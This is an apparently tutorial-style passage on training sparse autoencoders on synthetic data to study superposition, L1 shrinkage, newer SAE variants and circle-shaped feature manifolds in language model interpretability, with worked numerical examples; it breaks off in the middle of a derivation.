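# Toy experiments with sparse autoencoders on low-dimensional synthetic data, and what they show about large language models

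## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why train one on synthetic data?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers use SAEs mainly on large language models. They hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a language, a topic or a type of punctuation, and that together the directions form a readable inventory of what the model represents. Nobody knows the true inventory, so researchers can't check an SAE's version directly. Some therefore train SAEs on synthetic data, which consists of vectors they built from known parts, often in few enough dimensions to draw.

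### Features as directions, and superposition

A language model turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, which it recomputes at every layer. This list is called an activation vector, and it is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Individual entries, or neurons, seldom have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

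Many researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. On this view, a feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, and the model represents it by adding a fixed vector, scaled by the feature's strength, to the activation. If two features with directions v₁ and v₂ are active at strengths a₁ and a₂, the activation is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more than n properties. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not all perpendicular.

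An example with three features in a plane shows how this can work. Suppose their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and leaves the correct one. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU then leaves the right features, but at half their strength. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero. Superposition therefore causes little error only when features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent most of the time.

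A network can learn this arrangement in training without anyone building it in. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They generated lists of feature values, each zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, and trained a small network to compress each list x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and restore it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). When features were dense, the network kept only as many as it had dimensions and dropped the rest. As the researchers made features sparser, the network fitted more of them in, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in other shapes, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. They expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that these shapes would.

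They also listed ways to deal with superposition. One was to leave the trained model unchanged and search its activations for the directions, a problem mathematicians call sparse coding or dictionary learning.

### The equations, and one input worked through

An SAE is a simple tool for that search. It consists of two steps:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes f, a list of non-negative numbers. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent (a hidden unit of the SAE). The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's decoder direction (a column of W_d), then adds the results and a constant vector b_d to get the reconstruction x̂. There are usually more latents than x has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. They subtracted b_d from x before encoding,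 which only changes the value of b_e. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) still uses the same two equations.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average, over many inputs, of

||x − x̂||² + λ Σ f

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations times a weight λ, which favours explanations that use few latents. The sum is a substitute for the number of active latents, which gradient descent cannot optimise directly. However, making every activation slightly too small also lowers the sum, so the penalty leads to systematic underestimation of the activations, known as shrinkage.

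Consider an SAE with two latents on two-dimensional data. Its decoder directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its encoder subtracts 0.5 from each coordinate of the input. b_d is zero and λ is 0.4. The input is x = (3, 0.2), where the 0.2 might be noise.

- Before the ReLU, the encoder's values are 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. After it, f = (2.5, 0).
- The decoder returns x̂ = 2.5 × (1, 0) = (2.5, 0).
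- The squared error is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29 and the penalty is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0, for a loss of 1.29.

The bias of −0.5 has silenced the second latent, as intended. It has also taken 0.5 off the first one.

Researchers hold decoder directions to unit length because rescaling could otherwise lower the penalty with no gain in sparsity or accuracy. In the same example, suppose the first decoder direction were (10, 0), and the encoder weights and bias for that latent were ten times smaller. The latent's activation would be 0.25, and the reconstruction would still be (2.5, 0), but the penalty would drop from 1.0 to 0.1 and the loss from 1.29 to 0.39. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives this reason for constraining the decoder. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to weight each activation in the penalty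 by the length of its decoder direction. The penalty in the example would then be 0.4 × 10 × 0.25 = 1.0, the same as before the rescaling.

Researchers usually report two numbers for a trained SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active per input. Explained variance is the share of the data's variance that the reconstruction accounts for. It equals one minus the ratio of the total squared reconstruction error to the total squared distance of the data from their mean.

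Variants of the SAE differ mostly in how they decide which latents may fire:

- A **ReLU SAE** is the version above, with an L1 penalty.
- A **TopK SAE** keeps the k largest activations on each input, sets the others to zero and needs no L1 penalty.
- A **JumpReLU SAE** gives each latent a learned threshold. Below it the latent outputs zero, and above it the full value.

With the encoder biases set to zero, a TopK SAE with k = 1 and a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.5 would both return (3, 0) for the input (3, 0.2). Both remove the noise in the second coordinate without shrinking the first. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty that it could lower by lengthening its directions, so they don't need to be unit length, but *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports slightly lower error with unit-length directions and uses them.

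### What known features make possible

None of these quantities refers to the true features. An SAE with one latent for the positive half of every coordinate axis and one for the negative half would reconstruct every possible vector exactly, yet it would have learned nothing about the data. Its L0 would show the problem in this extreme case, but no such test exists for less extreme ones. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would measure whether an SAE on a language model was working, and found nothing satisfactory. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied SAEs to transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with random weights, which have learned nothing from text, and found that the usual quality metrics were broadly similar to those for trained transformers.

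Experimenters build synthetic data from components they choose, called true features, so they know each feature's direction and its strength on every input. They can count how many of the true features an SAE found and see what it learned in place of the others. They can also change a single property of the data, such as how often two features occur together, and see the effect. Researchers can't do any of this directly with a language model.

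The experiment that set the pattern for later ones appeared in December 2022, three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the company Conjecture, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tested whether an SAE recovers the true features or finds other directions that also reconstruct the data well. For the true features, they drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each data point was a sum of five features on average, each scaled by a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

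To choose which features were present, the researchers drew a sample from a multivariate normal distribution with random correlations and converted each coordinate into a probability. They made the probabilities decay exponentially along the list of features, so that some were common and others rare, and rescaled them so that five features were present on average. They then flipped a biased coin for each feature to determine whether it was present. The flips were independent, so once the probabilities are known, the presence of one feature does not help predict another. This dependence is weaker than one would expect in language, where the features for physics and for equations presumably appear in the same sentences.

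To score the result they took each true feature, found the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity to it, and averaged these maxima over all true features. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For G true features v_g and decoder directions d_j,

score = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(v_g, d_j)

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge called this the mean max cosine similarity. For the three directions from the plane and the two-latent SAE above, the best matches are 1 for v₁, 0.87 for v₂ and −0.5 for v₃, which has no latent near it, so the average is 0.46. The order of the latents does not affect the score, and neither do duplicate latents or latents that match nothing. Random directions also produce some similarity, so a score should be reported with the level expected by chance.

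With a suitable penalty, the decoder directions came close to the true features, which slightly surprised the researchers. The suitable range was fairly wide, with coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3. The researchers averaged the error over 256 dimensions and the penalty over 512 latents, so this range corresponds to λ between about 0.015 and 0.15 in the loss given above. SAEs with up to eight times as many latents as there were true features still recovered nearly all of the features. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE reconstructed the data well but missed the true features, so even in this favorable setting a low error did not prove that it had found them. Larger SAEs appeared to need larger coefficients, partly because dividing the penalty by the number of latents weakens it as the SAE grows. Sharkey later regretted averaging the penalty this way.

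The same report also covers SAEs trained on a language model with 31 million parameters, where the results were worse. The researchers had no true features to compare against, so they used indirect signs, such as whether SAEs of different sizes learned the same directions. They did in the toy data when the settings were right, but in the language model the average similarity never exceeded about 0.4. Possible reasons include SAEs that were too small or undertrained, noise, too little superposition in the toy data, and language model features that are not single fixed directions.

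In early 2023, the same researchers followed up with the slides *Minor sparse coding update*, using toy data with eight features per dimension and a much smaller language model, whose main activation vectors had 16 dimensions instead of 256. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* (2023) describes the plots for the toy data and the language model as much more similar than before. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the researchers had changed both the toy data and the language model at once. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) reports that the toy result held up when others repeated it. Later in 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to language models and found many latents that people could interpret, as did Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, working in parallel, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*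 (2024). Finding interpretable latents does not show that an SAE has recovered the true features, which could be tested only on the toy data.

### Two ways to make the data

Toy experiments get their vectors in one of two ways, which affects what they can show. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge drew the data directly from a distribution they chose. Others first train a small network like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition* and then train the SAE on its hidden activations h.

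Drawing the data directly lets the experimenter set every feature's direction, frequency and strength, and place features on a circle or a sphere as easily as along a line. Random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines typically around 0.06 in absolute value, so features interfere little unless many are active. The weakness of this method is that the data contain only what the experimenter thought to include.

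With a small trained network, the experimenter chooses the inputs and training determines the direction of each feature. The directions are still known, since they are the columns of W, but they may form opposite pairs or triangles that overlap far more than random vectors do. The network may also have dropped some features altogether. No SAE can recover those from h, so a score that counts them as misses understates the SAE's performance. This design is a step closer to a language model because training produces the geometry, but the task is very small, and Elhage and colleagues doubted that the geometry would generalise.

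A reader of any toy result should ask what the experimenter built into the data, what the score measured, and what was then checked on a real model. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, by Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), is a good example. Their synthetic data had 512 true features, each a random direction in 256 dimensions, with 36 active at a time. They set k in their TopK SAEs to exactly 36, a number nobody knows for a language model. They measured whether directions that two separately trained SAEs agree on are more likely to be true features. Broadly they are, with a correlation of 0.625, but each SAE also had a cluster of roughly 5 to 15 directions that the other shared and that resembled no true feature. Without knowing the true features, a researcher would have counted those directions among them. Marks and colleagues then added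 a training term that rewards agreement, which cut the reconstruction error by up to 21 per cent on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Because that test measured reconstruction, the evidence that agreement indicates true features comes only from the synthetic data.

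## Why does a sparsity penalty make features look weaker than they are?

Smaller activations lower the L1 penalty, so training settles on activations slightly below the accurate values. An example with a single feature is enough to calculate this gap.

### One feature under an L1 penalty

Suppose the data contain one feature, which is either absent or present at strength g. The SAE has one latent, its decoder direction matches the feature's exactly, and both biases are zero. If the latent's activation is a when the feature is present, the loss on that input is

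(a − g)² + λa

The slope of this expression in a is 2(a − g) + λ, which is zero at

a = g − λ/2

For g = 2 and λ = 1, the best activation is 1.5. This gives a loss of 1.75 (0.25 from error and 1.5 from the penalty), while the true value of 2 would give a loss of 2. The SAE has the right direction and could reconstruct the input perfectly, but its loss is lowest when the activation is three quarters of the feature's true strength. For g below λ/2, the formula gives a negative number. Activations can't be negative, so the best activation is zero and the feature vanishes.

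The deficit of λ/2 is the same at every strength, so weak features lose a larger share of theirs:

| True strength g | Best activation for λ = 1 | Share of the strength kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 95% |

This shrinkage distorts comparisons between features. A feature of strength 10 is five times as strong as one of strength 2, but its latent is 6.3 times as active.

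How often the feature occurs does not affect how much the penalty shrinks it. If the feature is present with probability p, the expected loss is p × [(a − g)² + λa], because inputs without the feature add no loss. The factor p scales the whole expression, so it does not change which value of a minimizes it.

That result holds only when the decoder bias b_d is zero. The bias is added to every reconstruction and incurs no penalty, so a trained SAE can move part of a common feature into it. With a free decoder bias, the same calculation gives a = g − λ/(2(1 − p)). The deficit is only 2 per cent larger than λ/2 at p = 0.02, but it is twice λ/2 at p = 0.5. Frequency should therefore matter only for features present on a sizeable share of inputs.

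If the feature's strength g varies between inputs, the best activation for each input is ReLU(g − λ/2), which a one-layer encoder can compute with a bias of −λ/2. The SAE in the earlier worked example had λ = 0.4 and subtracted 0.5 from each coordinate of the input (3, 0.2), for a loss of 1.29. Subtracting λ/2 = 0.2 instead would still have set the second latent to zero, and the activations (2.8, 0) would have reduced the loss to 1.20.

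Statisticians know the formula from the Lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"), a regression method with an L1 penalty on its coefficients. The penalty selects variables by setting small coefficients to zero, but it also shrinks the remaining coefficients towards zero. SAE researchers want only the selection. Statisticians can avoid the shrinkage by using the Lasso to choose the variables and then fitting those variables again without the penalty.

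### The test on Pythia-70m

Wright and Sharkey described the problem in SAEs in 2024, calling it feature suppression, and tried a version of this remedy. Their loss divides the squared error by the number of dimensions d and gives the penalty a coefficient c. Multiplying their loss by d gives the loss above with λ = cd, so the predicted activation is g − cd/2. They used Pythia-70m, a small open language model whose activations have 512 dimensions, and set c to 0.002, so the predicted deficit is about 0.51.

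They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each of the model's six layers and compared the length of each reconstruction with the length of its input. The average ratio was between about 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last.

They then gave each latent an adjustable factor that multiplies its activation, and trained these factors and the decoder without the penalty. They froze the encoder so that the same latents fired on the same inputs. When they let the encoder train too, far more latents fired. This fine-tuning with the encoder frozen reduced the squared error by about 9 per cent. They also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. The fine-tuning removed about 24 per cent of the increase in perplexity that the original SAEs had caused. Training only the factors reduced the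 error by 6 per cent and the increase in perplexity by 16 per cent, while continuing the original training reduced each by less than 1 per cent.

The gains show that the penalty had added to the error, but more than 90 per cent of the error remained. Some of that may still be shrinkage, because multiplying all of a latent's activations by the same factor can't undo a constant deficit. With λ = 1, a latent whose feature occurs at strengths 1 and 5 has activations of 0.5 and 4.5. The best single factor is about 1.12, which gives 0.56 and 5.05. The strong activation is then slightly too large, and the weak one is still little more than half its correct value.

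The factors can also be used to test the one-feature formula. If the formula is right and the deficit is constant, weak features should need larger factors, and frequency should not matter. Wright and Sharkey examined layer 5 in detail and found that the logarithm of a latent's average strength had a correlation of −0.71 with its factor, as predicted. The absolute increase in activation had almost no correlation with strength (−0.08), which is also consistent with a constant deficit, although the correlation rose to 0.38 when they controlled for frequency.

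The prediction about frequency failed. The logarithm of a latent's frequency correlated with its factor at 0.79, so common latents needed more correction than rare ones. The correlation was still 0.65 after controlling for strength. The decoder bias would produce an effect in this direction, but probably one too small to explain the correlation. On average, about 50 of the 2,048 latents in that layer fired on each token, so a typical latent fired on 2 or 3 per cent of tokens. At that frequency, the formula above adds only 2 or 3 per cent to the deficit.

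Wright and Sharkey discussed another way frequency could matter, called regression dilution. Noise in the input to a regression lowers the best slope, even without a penalty. Suppose an encoder reads a feature's strength with added noise, and that the strength has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1. The best multiplier for the reading is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Wright and Sharkey hypothesized that this effect is stronger for rare latents, because overlap with other features causes a larger share of their activations.

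Regression dilution doesn't explain the correlation between the factors and frequency, though it may well occur. It would weaken the rare latents most, but the fine-tuning raised the common ones most. It also originates in the encoder, which was frozen, so Wright and Sharkey still expected the factors to be unrelated to frequency. The toy model was therefore right about feature strength in this language model, but it missed something about frequency that nobody has yet identified.

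### The refinement test

A finer correction adjusts every activation on every input separately. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI paper that brought TopK SAEs to language models, uses it as a test for shrinkage:

1. Run the encoder on an input and record which latents are active.
2. Keep this set of latents and the decoder fixed.
3. Find the non-negative activations of these latents that minimise the squared error, with no penalty.

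If the new activations are larger on average, the SAE had underestimated them. In the one-feature example, refinement would turn 1.5 back into 2.

The OpenAI researchers found that refinement raised the activations of ReLU SAEs on average, while the changes in TopK SAEs were smaller and neither consistently up nor down. Refinement reduced the error in both but closed only part of the gap in error between them, so the ReLU SAEs must have had other faults too, such as worse decoder directions or a worse choice of active latents.

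*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* supports the same conclusion. The researchers took ReLU SAEs trained on a one-layer language model, froze the encoder and decoder directions, and learned only a scaling factor and a shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but accounted for only a small part of the advantage of the gated SAEs they were proposing. The penalty also affects which directions an SAE learns, and correcting the activations afterwards does not change those directions.

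*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, applied the refinement test to toy data again. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions, with each feature absent on 95 per cent of inputs. The network represented 22 of the features and dropped the ten least important. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's hidden activations and compared an L1 SAE (λ = 0.1) with a TopK SAE (k = 4). Both had about four active latents per input.

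Refinement cut the L1 SAE's squared error by 91.2 per cent and raised its activations by 22.5 per cent on average. It also cut the TopK SAE's error by 64.8 per cent, but lowered its activations by only 0.05 per cent. The evidence for shrinkage is therefore the rise in the L1 SAE's activations rather than the drop in error, which was also large for the TopK SAE, which has no penalty. Each SAE used four latents per input, although on average only about one of the 22 represented features is present, and refinement can reduce the error just by raising some overlapping latents and lowering others.

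Bal's result matches the language-model result on the direction of the bias, but differs on how much of the error refinement removes. Before refinement, the average errors over three training runs were 0.0143 for the L1 SAE and 0.0106 for the TopK SAE. Applying the percentages to these averages gives roughly 0.0013 and 0.0037 after refinement, so the L1 SAE ended with the smaller error, even though the L1 SAEs had found only 77 per cent of the represented features, against 100 per cent for TopK. Toy data can therefore be used to predict the direction of the bias in a language model, but they are a poor guide to how much of the error a correction will remove.

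### How newer SAEs avoid the bias

The encoder of a ReLU SAE detects which features are present and estimates how strong they are. The L1 penalty helps detection but harms estimation, and the encoder uses the same bias for both. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the conflict with a case like the earlier worked example, where the bias that suppressed the noise also lowered the correct activation. The newer designs separate detection from estimation.

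A Gated SAE has two encoder paths. The gate determines whether a latent fires, and the magnitude path sets its activation if it does. The two paths share their directions to save parameters, and differ only in scale and bias. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate.

The gate is either open or closed, so it provides no gradient to learn from. Training therefore penalises the values that determine whether the gate opens, and adds a term that requires those values to reconstruct the input. In the one-feature case they still shrink to g − λ/2, but the magnitude path sets the size of the SAE's output. The SAE therefore outputs 2 for a feature of strength 2, while a feature weaker than λ/2 still fails to open the gate.

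In a TopK SAE, which has no penalty, the only pressure on the latents that survive the selection is to reconstruct the input.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues train JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each active latent, whatever its activation. For one feature, the loss is (a − g)² + λ if the latent is active, which is lowest at a = g, and g² if the latent is inactive. The latent should therefore be active when g is above √λ, and its activation should then equal g. For g = 2 and λ = 1, the loss is 1 if the latent is active with a = 2, and 4 if it is inactive. Small changes to the threshold usually don't change the loss on a given input, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the threshold with an approximate gradient that they compute from inputs near it. On Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, their SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs with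 the same L0, and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs.

All three designs still lose features that are too weak for selection. What they avoid is the underestimation of the features they keep.

By 2026 these designs had largely replaced the L1 SAE in work on language models. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of its Gemma 3 models. Qwen has released TopK SAEs with k = 100 for one of its language models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU with an L0 penalty, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK explicitly to avoid shrinkage.

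Another popular variant is BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active latents across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art and includes L1 SAEs for comparison. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on Qwen3-8B, but not L1 SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs also train smaller subsets of their latents to reconstruct the input on their own.

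The L1 SAE's results on language models help explain the change. In *SAEBench* (2025), which compares SAE designs on eight measures, other methods beat the ReLU SAE on five. It did worst on how well the language model still predicts text when it runs on the reconstructions. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) offers two possible reasons for such differences: ReLU SAEs reconstruct less accurately, or shrinkage leads them to learn different and perhaps less faithful features. The second is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why post-hoc corrections fail to close the gap.

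Researchers are still working on L1 penalties. Chaudhry and Yano (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose an L1 penalty whose weights adapt during training, and argue that it removes the bias. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a penalty on activations even to TopK SAEs, because leaving it out has a drawback. The paper studies how SAEs represent the single direction along which a model's activations vary most. An SAE can reconstruct a vector of length 1 in that direction with one latent that points the same way, at activation 1, or with two latents that point 60 degrees to either side, both at activation 1, because their sideways components cancel. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training a TopK SAE that allows two active latents doesn't favor the first. An L1 penalty does favor it, because the activations sum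 to 1 instead of 2.

The researchers trained separate SAEs on GPT-2, and those trained with the penalty agreed more closely on their latents. The penalty should also bring back some shrinkage, according to the one-feature formula. So the size of L1 shrinkage in a toy experiment has little bearing on most SAEs in use today, but how the penalty influences the choice of directions is still an open question.

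### Small reconstructions without a penalty

Wright and Sharkey used the length of the reconstructions as a sign of shrinkage. But reconstructions can be too short even without a sparsity penalty, and the simplest cause is a slightly wrong decoder direction. Suppose a latent's direction differs from the true feature's by an angle δ. The reconstruction closest to the input is then the input's projection onto the latent's direction, which has activation g cos δ and is cos δ times as long as the input. Making it longer would increase the error. At 30 degrees the ratio is 0.87, in the middle of the range that Wright and Sharkey found in the first five layers of Pythia-70m. Such angles are unavoidable when the data are points on a circle, because a few fixed directions can't match every point.

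With the penalty added, the best activation is g cos δ − λ/2, and the length of the reconstruction does not show how much of the shortfall comes from cos δ and how much from λ/2. A ratio below 1 therefore does not prove L1 shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* makes the general point that if no overall rescaling would improve the reconstructions, their mean squared length equals that of the inputs minus the mean squared error. If an SAE's mean squared error is a quarter of the inputs' mean squared length, its reconstructions should have a ratio of about √0.75 = 0.87, even if nothing has biased its activations.

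The same paper therefore measures shrinkage with a different quantity, the relative reconstruction bias:

γ = E[||x̂||²] / E[x̂ · x]

where E is the average over inputs. Dividing all reconstructions by γ minimises the squared error, so γ is 1 when no rescaling would help and below 1 when the reconstructions are too short for their own directions. In the one-feature example, with x̂ = 1.5 and x = 2, γ is 2.25/3 = 0.75. For the direction that is 30 degrees off and has no penalty, both averages equal g² cos² δ and γ is 1. With both the angle and the penalty (g = 2, λ = 1), the activation is 1.23. The length ratio is then 0.62 and γ is 0.71.

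By this measure, SAEs trained on language models do show shrinkage. On the one-layer model, ReLU SAEs had γ below 1, and it fell further as the penalty grew, while Gated SAEs stayed close to 1. Results on Pythia-2.8B were similar. The size of the bias varies with the data. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports γ of about 0.98 for SAEs on a model trained on chess games and about 0.80 for SAEs on a model trained on Othello. A constant deficit could produce this difference if the Othello features were weaker relative to the penalty, but the paper does not establish the cause.

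In Wright and Sharkey's data, fine-tuning without the penalty raised the length ratios in the first five layers to between 0.92 and 0.98. This closed 45 to 80 per cent of the shortfall, depending on the layer. The rest could come from inaccurate directions, features the SAE lacks, or the part of the constant deficit that multiplying by a factor can't correct.

Superposition can also make features look weak, even without a sparsity penalty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses SAEs with no L1 penalty and no biases, whose encoder is the transpose of the decoder. One example uses the triangle of directions described earlier. When the three features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, they largely cancel, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The reconstruction has 0.87 times the length of the input, but γ is 1 because the reconstruction is the right length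 for the one direction it uses.

In another example, the first feature has a dimension to itself, while the second and third point in opposite directions along the other dimension. Their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which was the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third looks absent. Yet the reconstruction has no error and a length ratio of 1. No encoder could recover the original strengths from this vector alone, because an input with strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same vector.

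Cui and colleagues prove that their SAE recovers all strengths correctly in the limit of extreme sparsity, where hardly any input contains more than one feature. Their assumptions are narrow, and SAEs with biases and a separate encoder can behave differently. But the cancellation in the second example happens before any SAE processes the data, so a length ratio of 1, or a γ of 1, does not guarantee that an SAE recovers the true strengths.

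## What does a sparse autoencoder learn from points on a circle?

In every example so far, a feature had one direction and only its strength varied, but some features of language models aren't like this. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and the months of the year in the same way. The day determines the angle, so no single direction stands for "day of the week". Researchers call a feature whose values lie on a curved shape a feature manifold.

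An SAE can only add up fixed directions, but the points on a circle lie in infinitely many directions. The simplest test is to train an SAE on points x = (cos θ, sin θ) on the unit circle, with every angle θ equally likely. All points have length 1, so the strength of the feature is constant.

### Four, eight and twenty-four latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points on a circle. For SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents, they plotted the decoder directions, the reconstructed points and the part of the circle on which each latent fires. Each latent fires on an arc. With more latents, the decoder directions move closer together and the arcs get shorter. They call this tiling, meaning that each latent covers one region of the manifold and together the latents cover all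 of it.

The total loss fell slowly as the number of latents grew, and it levelled off only after dozens. The data seem to need fewer, since four latents, one for each half of each of the plane's two axes, can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. Michaud and colleagues studied the circle because they worried that an SAE might use latents on a common manifold instead of on rare features.

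An earlier experiment in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* used SAEs with 2 and 10 latents, trained for 20,000 steps with λ = 0.1. With two latents, both had to be active on every point, and the SAE relied on its decoder bias b_d. Activations can't be negative, so without the bias two latents can reconstruct only the points between their directions. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a bias of (−1, −1), the activations 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ reconstruct the whole circle. The SAE with ten latents behaved like Michaud and colleagues' larger SAEs. Its bias stayed near zero, its directions spread out around the circle, and only some latents were active on each point.

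### Why more latents lower the loss

A short calculation, which comes from neither paper, explains the slow fall. It assumes fixed decoder directions and the best possible activations for every point. The resulting loss is therefore a lower bound for a trained SAE with those directions, whose one-layer encoder may not be able to compute those activations.

Suppose first that the SAE must reconstruct every point exactly, so that only the L1 penalty can vary. Take the point at 30 degrees, which is (0.87, 0.5):

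- Four latents at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees reconstruct it with activations of 0.87 and 0.5, which sum to 1.37.
- Eight latents, 45 degrees apart, reconstruct it with 0.37 from the latent at 0 degrees and 0.71 from the one at 45 degrees. The sum is 1.07.
- Twenty-four latents, 15 degrees apart, include one at exactly 30 degrees. Its activation is 1, and so is the sum.

All three reconstructions are perfect, but the first has the largest penalty. The lengths of two perpendicular vectors add up to much more than the length of their sum, while for two vectors at a small angle the difference is small. The activations must sum to at least 1, because unit vectors scaled by activations with a smaller total can't add up to a vector of length 1.

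For n evenly spaced directions, the cheapest exact code uses the two latents on either side of the point. Let ψ be the angle between the point and the line midway between these two latents. The activations then sum to

cos ψ / cos(π/n)

This is 1 when the point lies on one of the two directions and 1/cos(π/n) when it lies midway between them. Averaging over the gap, from ψ = −π/n to ψ = π/n, gives

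average sum = tan(π/n) / (π/n)

with angles in radians. The result is 1.273 for four latents, 1.055 for eight and 1.006 for 24. Three latents are the fewest that can reconstruct the circle without help from the bias, and their average is 1.654. For the two latents with a bias of (−1, −1), the average of 1 + cos θ + 1 + sin θ is 2, and no other angle between the two directions does better.

The same calculation shows why the directions spread out evenly. If the gaps between neighbouring directions have widths g₁, g₂ and so on, the average sum is

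(1/π) × [tan(g₁/2) + tan(g₂/2) + ...]

The gap widths always add up to a full circle. The tangent is convex, meaning it rises more and more steeply, so if the gaps start out equal, widening one adds more to the total than narrowing another by the same amount removes. The total is therefore smallest when all gaps are equal. Four latents with gaps of 60, 120, 60 and 120 degrees give an average of 1.470, compared with 1.273 for four gaps of 90 degrees. Moving the decoder bias away from zero would not lower the total further, because evenly spaced directions are balanced around the circle.

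The gains from extra latents shrink quickly. For small x, tan(x)/x is about 1 + x²/3, so the average sum exceeds 1 by about π²/(3n²), or 3.3/n². Doubling the number of latents removes about three quarters of the remaining excess. But some excess always remains, so an SAE that could find the ideal code would still gain a little from another latent.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a similar conclusion for data of any shape. He studies the same loss, with unit-length directions and an L1 penalty, and also assumes ideal activations. As the number of latents grows, the best solution divides the data ever more finely until every ray (every direction from the origin in which there are data) has its own latent. Dorrell's proof needs up to N(N + 1)/2 latents for N data points, a number he calls unrealistic. On a circle, every point lies on its own ray,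 so the division can continue indefinitely, but the formula above shows that almost all of the gain comes while there are still few latents.

Adding latents makes each one fire more rarely, but it does not reduce the number active at once. In the exact code, two latents are active on almost every point, whether the SAE has four latents or 24. Finer tiling therefore lowers the L1 penalty while L0 stays close to 2.

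### What the penalty does to the reconstruction

Training does not require exact reconstruction, so the penalty also causes shrinkage. For a single feature, it lowered the activation by λ/2. On the circle, two latents usually combine to reconstruct a point, and the shrinkage is slightly different.

Let m be the unit vector midway between the two active latents. For any reconstruction x̂ between their directions, the two activations sum to (x̂ · m)/cos(π/n), so the loss is

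||x − x̂||² + λ (x̂ · m)/cos(π/n)

Setting its slope to zero gives

x̂ = x − [λ / (2 cos(π/n))] m

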